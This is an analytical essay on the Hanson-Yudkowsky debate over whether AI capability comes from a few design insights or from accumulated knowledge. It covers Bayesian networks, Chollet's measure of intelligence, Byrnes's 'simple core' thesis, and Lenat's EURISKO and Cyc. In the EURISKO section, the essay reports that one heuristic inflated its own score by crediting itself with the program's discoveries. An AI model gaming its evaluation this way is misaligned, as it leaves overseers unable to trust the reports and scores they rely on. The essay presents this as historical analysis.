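# Architecture or Accumulated Knowledge: What General Intelligence Rests On, and the Case for Bayesian-Network-Style Structure

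## The question and its terms

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how machines might gain general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. On 8 December, Yudkowsky asked what share of the work of building an AI comes down to a few large insights and what share is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". An insight here is a new general idea about how to build or train a system so that it performs better across many tasks. The nitty-gritty is the many separate facts, skills and routines that a capable mind also seems to need and that no single idea supplies.

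Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked at the non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued mostly in posts and comments on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, along with the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" was their slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

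Yudkowsky and Hanson originally disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly outrun everyone else, a narrower question than the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a single system, once able to improve its own design, could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks, or perhaps a couple of years, with little outside help. Hanson was content for people to work on that possibility but thought it unlikely. In his experience, innovation came from many separate contributions by many people, and he saw no reason for AI to differ.

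### What Hanson meant by architecture and content

On 7 December Hanson tried to identify the central point of the disagreement. He defined the content of a system as its "small modular features" and its architecture as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if an engineer can add, remove or replace it without reworking the rest. In a spelling checker, each word in the dictionary is content, and the method for comparing a typed word with the dictionary is architecture.

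The distinction mattered to him because content is easy to share. If many developers built AIs to common standards, and the AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, with architecture making little difference, the whole industry might grow very fast. But it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead of the others. To do so, it would need something they lacked, and the obvious candidate is a series of powerful ideas about design.

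Hanson estimated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together improve it by a factor of about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. Three days later he put the growth that Yudkowsky's scenario required at over twenty orders of magnitude, measuring capacity as something like economic output. Yudkowsky did not accept that figure as the growth in a single week. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, then more growth after that. The number of insights the scenario needs therefore depends a good deal on how much of the growth they have to explain.

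Hanson's definition combines two tests, importance and modularity, which may not agree. It also makes architecture important by definition, so it is slightly odd to then ask how important architecture is. A better question is how much of the difference between a weak system and a strong one comes from the general design, including its learning procedure, and how much comes from the knowledge the system holds.

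### Neural networks in brief

The debate took place before neural networks came to dominate AI, so its terms need some care when applied to current systems. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and sends on a result. The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, mainly the weights it gives to inputs. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, describes parameters as learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs.

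Training is the process that sets the parameters. The network makes a prediction from an example, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. These steps repeat for many more examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token after another. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. When a transformer processes a token, it draws on other tokens in the passage, and it calculates how much weight to give each one based on the passage itself.

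Machine-learning papers usually use "architecture" only for the layout of the network, meaning how many layers it has and which units are connected. Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word more broadly for the general design of a mind, so in their sense the architecture also includes the training procedure.

### Where the two words blur

Even with these definitions, it is difficult to classify real features as architecture or content. In *Architecture*, an entry on the AI safety wiki Issawiki, the writer admits to being unsure how to tell the two apart and lists several awkward cases.

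A data structure designed for a particular task is hard to classify as content or architecture. A chess program may store the board as a set of binary numbers, each with one digit for each of the 64 squares, because this makes legal moves quick to compute. This representation is useful for little besides chess, so it looks like content. But replacing it would mean rewriting much of the program, so by the test of modularity it looks like architecture. If the same programmer then invents another structure for another game, it isn't obvious whether they have added content or architecture.

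A training set is easier to classify as content, because it is full of particular facts and developers can replace it without changing the program. Yet the choice of examples also shapes what a system notices in general. Hanson himself observed that parents direct a child's attention to useful patterns as well as telling the child things, and a developer who selects and orders training data does something similar.

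Extra compute is neither architecture nor accumulated knowledge. If a developer trains the same design on the same data for ten times as long, the resulting network may well perform better, though nobody has written down a new fact or had a new idea. In 2008 this possibility came up only to be dismissed. Yudkowsky listed it among the ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second, and run the best available neural network on it.

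The trained network is probably the hardest case for Hanson's definition. It holds a huge number of facts, which should make it the clearest example of content, but training spreads those facts over the weights. An engineer ordinarily can't remove one fact without affecting the rest, the way one can delete a word from a dictionary. The network's knowledge therefore lacks the modularity that made content easy to trade in Hanson's picture.

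### The learning procedure and what it has learned

Distinguishing the learning procedure from its result clears up some of this confusion. Yudkowsky asked how far the AI problem can be compressed, and the answer can differ for the procedure and the result.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain as briefly how it tells a cat from a dog. They explain this gap by comparing noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for Go, and a system that plays it well has to store something closer to the full complexity of the game.

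Lillicrap and Kording expect broad competence to be even harder to compress, because so much of it concerns arbitrary facts about the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but no principle generates these facts. Their argument is based on the state of the art and is not a proof, and they allow that someone may yet find a compact description of trained networks. They also count only high-level code, not the large software libraries it calls to perform much of the computation.

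A more recent program resolves the worry about outside libraries by using none. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small transformer language model. The model has about four thousand parameters and learns to invent plausible names. Commercial models have billions of parameters, but making a network larger mostly means changing a few numbers in the file and adds hardly any lines to the basic algorithm. Karpathy comments that, beyond this algorithm, "everything else is just efficiency".

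That is a little generous, because developers of commercial systems keep training their models after the initial stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from such later techniques, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Still, a short program can produce a vast learned model, so "intelligence is simple" may be true of the learning procedure and false of what it learns.

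People on both sides have confused the two. According to a passage that Issawiki reproduces, Hanson cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had argued against the linguist Noam Chomsky that language has no simple, elegant theory, only many messy details to get right. Hanson took this to favour content. But the messy details are in the learned model, and a simple procedure might learn them all from examples. Norvig could then be right about language and Yudkowsky right about what an AI builder has to invent.

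The shortness of the code doesn't settle the point in Yudkowsky's favor either. A program's length is a poor measure of how many ideas went into it or how long they took to find. Karpathy describes his 200 lines as the culmination of a decade spent simplifying language models. And if a short program needs an enormous amount of human writing before it can do anything impressive, much of its ability comes from that writing.

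The line between procedure and result also differs from the line between architecture and content, as human biology shows. Lillicrap and Kording note that the genome holds at most about six billion bits (750 megabytes), much of it redundant, so whatever a baby starts with must be fairly compact compared with what an adult comes to know. Hanson replied to this kind of reasoning that babies inherit a good deal of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and he counted that information as content even though it is there before any learning. Yudkowsky counted the habit of looking for causes as architecture, while also calling it a kind of "knowledge". A system might have this habit from the start or learn it from experience.

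### Three things called content

"Content" is similarly ambiguous, which matters because people in the debate switch between its meanings. It can mean facts that people write into a machine by hand, as in Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense. It can also mean training data, such as the texts, images or game records from which a system learns, or what a trained model stores in its parameters.

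In 2008 Yudkowsky relied on the difference between data and stored knowledge. He pointed out that researchers could already obtain databases of standard examples, but they did not take one AI's finished concepts and install them in another, so each new system had to learn again from the examples. If two AIs see an apple and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. Hanson answered partly by citing Cyc, whose content was written by hand and meant to be shared, and partly by broadening the term "information" to include anything that helps a system focus its attention well, not only "direct facts" such as the capital of France. In 2011 he spoke of a mind's "routines" and "strategies" as well as the things it knows.

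For a present-day language model, the claim that AI needs a lot of content is wrong about hand-written facts but right about the other two senses, training data and stored knowledge. Developers write almost no facts into the model by hand, but they train it on an enormous amount of data, and it stores much of what the data contained. Knowledge can also cross Yudkowsky's barrier between systems more easily than it once seemed. USCC describes knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, often from the teacher's outputs. Stored knowledge can move between systems this way, though it moves as behaviour to imitate and the student still has to be trained.

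### Insight, knowledge or scale

Yudkowsky's question now has three answers worth comparing. His own answer was insight, meaning that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly a matter of deep ideas. Hanson's answer was knowledge. He thought good design helps, but a mind is powerful because of the large stock of useful things in it. The third answer, which neither man defended, is scale. On this view, fairly simple and general learning methods keep improving as developers give them more compute and data.

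The three differ over how much a learner needs to be given. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind could do more than a human while using less sensory data and fewer operations. Hanson thought a new system would have to inherit much of what humanity has already worked out. An advocate of scale expects learning to take a lot of data and computation, and proposes to supply both.

They also differ over what belongs in the design. Yudkowsky's prime example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. If he was right, a mind without something similar should be badly handicapped. On the scale view, a large enough neural network might learn to represent causes from its data, if it needs to represent them at all. A related disagreement is whether a system can reason without much stored knowledge. If it can, a compact system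 could be very capable and look up facts as needed, but this would not work if reasoning skill itself consists of thousands of learned particulars.

Hanson thought the record of AI research gave little reason to count on insights. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size will find them in reasonable time. He was right to separate the two, because intelligence could rest on ten ideas that take two centuries to discover. Progress would then be as slow as Hanson expected.

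Past progress should help decide between the answers, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from new ideas, scale or knowledge. The transformer, for example, was a new idea, but much of its value lay in making good use of large amounts of compute, which developers used to train models on more text. To estimate each factor's share, researchers have to hold some factors fixed while varying another, for instance by comparing an old method and a new one at equal training compute. The estimate may still depend on the amount of compute they choose, since some ideas help only in large systems.

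## The case that a few deep insights matter most

On 11 December 2008, near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky posted a list of his positions without defending them. He wrote that he and Hanson could argue about justifications only once it was clear what he believed. Near the bottom of the list, he claimed that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of many things, that it comes mostly from architecture, and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights. He admitted that he had not yet written much on the blog to support the claims about architecture.

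Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a system might owe its power to its ability to learn, even if that ability consisted of thousands of habits picked up through experience. Or architecture might matter enormously and still consist of several hundred small engineering improvements. Yudkowsky's argument that learning matters was much better than his argument that good design takes only a few ideas.

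He blamed the poor focus of early AI research partly on the limits of introspection. People can easily recite what they know but struggle to describe how they learn, so researchers tended to fill their machines with facts. Borrowing a term from calculus, he said they had missed the derivatives of knowledge. The first derivative is the rate at which a mind learns, and the second is the rate at which it gets better at learning. Cyc, with its hand-written statements about everyday life, seemed to him little better than a tape recorder.

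Knowing to look for causes is the only kind of knowledge he counted as architecture. A mind applies this knowledge as a habit as well as stating it as a fact. If a mind with this habit noticed that ice-cream sales and drownings rise together, it would ask whether one causes the other or hot weather causes both.

### Generating knowledge instead of storing it

Yudkowsky (2007) had argued for the value of insight at more length a year earlier in *Artificial Addition*, which imagines a world where people can add by instinct but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators rely on a table of sums that experts have typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred returns an error.

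A table of this kind needs 10,201 entries, and doubling its range would roughly quadruple its size. A schoolchild who knows the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length.

Some experts in the parable want to build a better calculator by storing more sums, or by letting the machine learn them from watching apples or reading the Web. Others would rather evolve a calculator or train a neural network. One expert thinks the only problem is a lack of computing power and predicts success on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Yudkowsky complains that they are all looking for a way to succeed without finding out what addition is.

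In a follow-up post, *Truly Part Of You*, he suggested testing whether someone really has a piece of knowledge by asking whether they could regenerate it if they lost it. A calculator that loses "seven plus six equals thirteen" needs a human to re-enter it, but a person who understands addition can work it out.

Yudkowsky also gave a real example. Researchers spent years trying to express common-sense reasoning in formal logic, where a conclusion stays proved and a program can discard the steps that led to it. Suppose a program concludes from a burglar alarm that there is a burglar. If it then receives a report of a small earthquake, it should probably withdraw the conclusion, since the earthquake explains the alarm. But if the police had reported the burglar, the earthquake should make no difference. The program therefore has to keep track of the reasons for its conclusions.

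Researchers responded with dozens of "non-monotonic" logics, which let a program take back its conclusions, and kept patching them as new problems appeared. The computer scientist Judea Pearl found a neater solution in Bayesian networks. These represent burglars and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm, and probability theory determines how evidence for one should affect belief in the other.

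In November 2008 Yudkowsky returned to this example to explain why logic had been the wrong tool. Logic preserves truth over any number of steps, but only if the premises are exactly true, and premises about burglars are only true most of the time. If each step in an argument holds 999 times in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a chain of ten steps is about 99% reliable, but a chain of a thousand is only about 37% reliable.

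He also thought that logical programs did very little of the thinking. When a program concludes that Socrates is mortal, a person has already picked Socrates out from his surroundings, decided that "human" is a useful category, and typed in the premises.

Pearl's work is good evidence that one idea can replace many patches. But it is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it because the idea worked. Arithmetic is an even more favourable example, since a few rules generate every sum. But the fact that clowns often hold balloons, Lillicrap and Kording's example, can't be derived from a rule, so anyone who forgot it would have to observe clowns again. A good learner can do that, but it then depends on the right data as well as the right principles.

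The parable has also aged badly in one respect. Two of the approaches Yudkowsky mocked were learning from the Web and training neural networks that nobody understands, which is roughly how developers build language models, and they did not have to work out what language is first. Yudkowsky saw a choice between storing answers and programming in the principle, and he gave little weight to a machine learning the principle from many examples.

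### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky also pointed to the origins of the human brain, which evolution put together haphazardly. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, he argued, people would be having this debate at that lower level of intelligence. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum that civilisation requires. He added that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to the limits of what is possible than its hardware.

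A related argument starts from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries at most two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (Lillicrap and Kording give 750 megabytes because they round the number of letters to three billion.) By a commonly quoted estimate, humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1.2% of single letters, which is around 37 million letters, or about 9 megabytes.

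Nine megabytes understates the difference, because a list of changes also has to record where each one goes. If the changes fall at random places, the shortest possible list takes a little over 40 megabytes, not counting stretches of DNA that one species has gained, lost or duplicated. But many of the changes have no effect, many others have nothing to do with the brain, and roughly half arose in the chimpanzee lineage. The part that gave humans their unusual abilities is probably much smaller than 40 megabytes, though we can't tell from these figures how much smaller.

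The calculation limits the innate design of the brain, including anything Hanson would count as inherited content, but not what the brain learns later, such as a language or a profession.

The calculation is also weak evidence for a small number of insights. Forty megabytes is about forty long books of plain text, which leaves room for many separate tricks. Even if only a few changes were important, they may not have been insights in a useful sense. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a few changes to growth might have produced more of the same tissue. Or humans might have become just clever enough to pass on what they learned, and culture might explain most of the remaining difference in ability.

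In his own reply to the argument from evolution, on 10 December, Hanson accepted that evolution's clumsiness suggests there are substantial improvements in architecture to be found. But he argued that this doesn't show how much minds owe to architecture and how much to content, or that anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the passage Hanson had quoted was about returns to better mind design, not about how far the AI problem compresses into insights. He claimed that these returns do not diminish before the human level, or for some time after it. He said that human intelligence is nothing special and has many visible flaws, so an AI could surpass it just by correcting them. He thought the thinking scientists do could be sped up at least a thousandfold, because they spend so little of their effort on key insights and so much on red herrings,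 silly ideas and going to the bathroom. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

I think Hanson wins this exchange.

A thousandfold speedup is three orders of magnitude, far short of the twenty or more that Hanson thought the scenario required. More importantly, Hanson had asked what makes minds powerful, but Yudkowsky's answer is about how much better a mind could become. Wasted effort is also easier to notice than to avoid, since a scientist often can't recognise a red herring until after following it.

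Yudkowsky expected that explaining intelligence would take more than one principle. In earlier work he had described it as the product of a complex set of principles, with many specialised subsystems that depend on one another. His later claim about deep insights is compatible with needing quite a few of them.

### A simple core still to be found

Steven Byrnes studies how the brain learns because he wants to prepare for AI that works in a similar way. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering work. He expects someone eventually to find a different kind of learning algorithm that needs far less of both.

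Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, like an untrained neural network. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how it works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. So there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

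For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, Byrnes offers an argument based on the genome instead. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to the brain's design.

Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes takes general intelligence to be the ability to figure out what one doesn't already know. Someone controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone running a research project to adapt their brain to the task. Byrnes thinks a good AI design would be just as flexible.

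He guesses from this that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He thinks it might take between zero and thirty person-years of research to reach superintelligence once the new approach looked clearly relevant to general intelligence. These numbers depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay. He also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he does not argue for this.

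An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely invented many years after they become possible, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites Pearl, whose simple account of causal inference came after decades of confusion. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they do little to show that there is one left to discover here. A reader of the essay points out that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm without establishing that it has one.

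Other readers question whether the brain is simple. One thinks it is messier than a language model and therefore poor evidence for a simple core. Byrnes can answer that the adult brain is messy because of what it has learned, while the learning algorithm has to fit in the genome. Another reader suspects that some of the algorithm lies outside the genes, in the cellular machinery that builds the brain. This is only a guess, but if true, it would weaken the genome argument somewhat.

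Readers also disagree about how much the cortex differs from existing AI. One thinks it does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a model that predicts the world, and that language models mainly lack something like the older brain structures beneath the cortex. If so, researchers might reach general intelligence by adding parts to a language model. Another notes that several rival designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that those designs share the transformer's general approach, so they may share its limits too. Their similar performance is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm that works quite differently.

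Byrnes's hardware estimate is easier to challenge. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, far more than a graphics card can hold. His estimate can be right only if a good algorithm needs many fewer adjustable numbers than the brain has connections.

### One method or many

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a self-described exploratory essay, states the disagreement more clearly. General intelligence is compact if one method can deal efficiently with most real-world problems, and an ensemble if it combines many narrow methods, perhaps creating new ones as needed. Improving a compact intelligence would improve its performance in every field at once, but an ensemble would have to learn each field more or less separately.

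The essay favours the ensemble for humans, citing how specialised perception is. People with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognising objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies are about as good at telling monkey faces apart as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

This evidence against Byrnes is weaker than it first appears. A general learning algorithm that saw mostly human faces might well develop a specialised region for them, and damage to that region would then destroy what the brain had learned. The essay also mentions evidence on the other side. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille. This suggests that the same tissue can learn very different things, but it doesn't show that its learning method is simple.

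Language models seem to have improved through a long series of changes, which is another problem for the idea of a simple core. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. But in a note he added to his earlier essay in July 2026, he calls the usual story of many accumulating improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that the story is true, he thinks it reflects language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

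*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) partly supports Byrnes by attributing much of this apparent algorithmic progress to better training data. It relies more on experience than on detailed evidence. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that newer training methods should count as algorithmic progress too. The reader credits one such method, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, with making advanced mathematics and programming possible for language models. If that is right, new ideas with broad effects have kept appearing within the approach that Byrnes expects to fail.

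### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave a more precise version of the claim that intelligence is about learning. He argued that a system's skill at a task is a poor measure of its intelligence because developers can raise that skill by building in the answers, as the programmers of a chess computer do, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

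To show how far data can go, he describes a program that stores a vast table of situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one in the table. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game while barely generalising at all. He thought the systems of 2019 had a similar weakness. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

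Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and depends on three quantities:

- priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning
- experience, the information it receives while learning
- generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what its priors and experience already cover

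Leaving out some details, a system's intelligence is its average, over the chosen tasks, of

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

for the level of skill it reaches. Chollet measures these quantities using algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing a new game equally well, but one needed a hundred games of practice and the other needed ten million. The first is far more intelligent on this definition, even though their play is identical.

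This fits Yudkowsky's view that learning matters more than knowing, but it offers little support for his claim about deep insights. Chollet rejects both the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs and the view that it starts as a blank slate. He also thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route around a small map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He concludes that building AI is open-ended work and "not a single one-time riddle to be solved".

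*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue that questions whether intelligence should be defined as efficient learning. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad idea reduces to it. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process.

The definition is also hard to apply to people. Their priors include whatever evolution left in the genome, and their experience includes years of sights and sounds, much of it irrelevant to the task. A researcher comparing a person with an AI has to decide how much of this to count. Chollet's partial solution was ARC, a set of puzzles he designed to require only basic knowledge that humans are born with or acquire very early.

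Hanson could accept Chollet's definition of intelligence and still keep his view of AI progress. Everything Hanson called content would count as either priors or experience, so a system that drew on more of humanity's knowledge to reach the same skill would score as less intelligent. But it might still be more useful and have more influence on the world. Chollet himself says skill is the right thing to measure when the only goal is to perform a particular task.

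## The case that accumulated knowledge matters most

Chollet's measure penalizes a system for what it already knows. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat, by contrast, came to believe that prior knowledge makes learning possible, and spent nearly forty years acting on that belief through his Cyc project. Hanson relied on Lenat's example in 2008, partly because Yudkowsky admired Lenat's earlier work. Yudkowsky had written that Lenat's program EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. In *I Heart CYC*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson answered that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should consider the lesson Lenat drew from it.

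### How EURISKO worked and why it stalled

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat built in the mid-1970s. He gave AM about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. AM made new concepts by altering the short programs that defined the old ones. For instance, it could take the definition of a set of sets, "a set whose members are all sets," and replace "set" with "list" to get a list of lists, which was also worth studying.

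After a promising start, AM ran out of interesting things to find. Its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and most small changes to a program that long produce nonsense. AM also couldn't discover heuristics for the new fields it reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown considered this its main limitation. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

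Lenat therefore designed EURISKO to work on its own heuristics. The program stored each heuristic as a record with labelled slots, the same format it used for mathematical operations and spaceships (Lenat, 1983). Some slots held the conditions for using the heuristic, others held the actions to take, and one held a score for how useful it had been. EURISKO chose a topic, took a promising task from that topic's list, ran the relevant heuristics and reviewed the results. Because heuristics were also records, a heuristic for improving records could improve other heuristics.

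For example, one heuristic recommended generalising anything that had worked many times. EURISKO applied it to a successful heuristic whose test for relevance joined its conditions with "and", and replaced the "and" with "or". EURISKO then considered the altered heuristic much more often, but it was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It tried them out and kept two, including a rule never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

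This freedom also let one new heuristic quickly earn almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually worked out what was happening and had to prevent the program's rules from changing a small part of its code.

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated battles between altered fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a very different fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the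 rules.

Lenat did much of the work himself. About every twelve hours of running time, he deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for the victory. EURISKO's discoveries were also mostly loopholes. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit.

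Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The program found no powerful new heuristics in elementary mathematics, which people had explored for centuries.

Lenat's main lesson in 1983 was that a suitable format for representing a program's knowledge was even more necessary than the discovery of new heuristics. Early attempts to alter heuristics had almost always produced rubbish. After he split the heuristics among many more slots, the average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, and the same kinds of change began to produce sensible results.

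Four years later, Lenat had a different explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote that EURISKO was ultimately limited because it had too little knowledge of the world to learn much more, not because of computing time or the need for new representations. They compared the program to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze.

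Hanson quoted the second lesson, but the first supports his case less well. A general format for knowledge is closer to architecture than to content, and Lenat had seen a change of format revive his program. The later explanation was a conjecture that nobody could yet test, because that required a huge store of everyday knowledge in a form a program could use. The stall also fit Yudkowsky's view that EURISKO lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large space of possibilities.

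### The Knowledge Principle

Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author in 1987, had helped to create expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. He and Lenat generalised from this work to their Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. They thought that only a small part of it could be generalised across fields without losing most of its power.

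Their best example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and his colleagues built to work out the structure of molecules. Given the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, Dendral had to find which arrangement of atoms matched a real sample. Each kind of knowledge reduced the number of candidates:

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---:|
| Possible shapes in three dimensions | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
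| Rules for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that asking a chemist was easier than trying to make the program search the whole space 43 million times faster. The example is slightly unfair to general methods, because the rules for reading magnetic resonance data let the program use an extra measurement of the sample. Part of the final drop, from about a million candidates to one, therefore comes from that measurement, although Dendral could not have used it without the rules.

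Many useful tasks needed surprisingly little knowledge. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, 50 to 1,000 rules were often enough for a program to match an ordinary practitioner. But such a program failed badly outside its speciality. They imagined a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty old car with measles.

They thought people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant fields. They called this the Breadth Hypothesis and admitted that it had less evidence than the Knowledge Principle. Language was one of their main examples. In the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", grammar doesn't reveal who is flying, so a reader has to know something about statues and aircraft.

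*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) had already described how broad knowledge might make learning faster. Suppose a program stores an analogy between treating an infection and fighting an invasion, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it also has a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it can propose a similar rule for medicine and fill in many of the details itself, whereas a program with only medical knowledge would have no military rule to copy.

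*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* claims that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. It counts even a strategy for deciding what to think about next as one more piece of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum were equally scornful of colleagues who hoped to find "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought" and those who wished for a bigger neural network. They thought a system's power came almost entirely from how much it knows.

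They proposed to build AI in three stages over about thirty years. First, people would write down a large body of common-sense knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough, it could learn faster by reading. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would have to do its own research.

The plan depends on how fast the system can learn from what it knows. Suppose people add 100,000 items a year by hand, and the system's own learning adds 10% of what it already knows each year. The system starts learning faster than people add items when it has a million, about the amount Lenat and Feigenbaum thought necessary. If it learns only 1% a year, it needs ten million. Knowledge speeds up learning in both cases, but the percentage depends on how good the learning procedure is. Lenat and Feigenbaum assumed that existing procedures were good enough.

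### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to carry out the first stage. Its staff wrote assertions in a formal language based on logic. For example, `(#$genls #$Tree-ThePlant #$Plant)` means that every tree is a plant. Another assertion is that plants eventually die. If a user asks whether trees die, Cyc's inference engine combines the two assertions and answers that they do.

Cyc could derive some facts from general rules instead of storing each one separately. Its builders could enter ten thousand groups of living things and then add one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one group includes the other. From that rule, Cyc could work out that no mouse is a moose, along with similar facts about most of the roughly fifty million other pairs. Yudkowsky admired this kind of economy in arithmetic, so his comparison of Cyc to a tape recorder was not quite accurate, although a person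 still had to supply the rule.

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that a knowledge base of under a million "frames", or concepts, would bring a significant improvement. They estimated that building it would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Their three rough estimates of how much people know all came to around a million. One, which they credited to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, was based on the assumption that a person stores four items in long-term memory every hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000.

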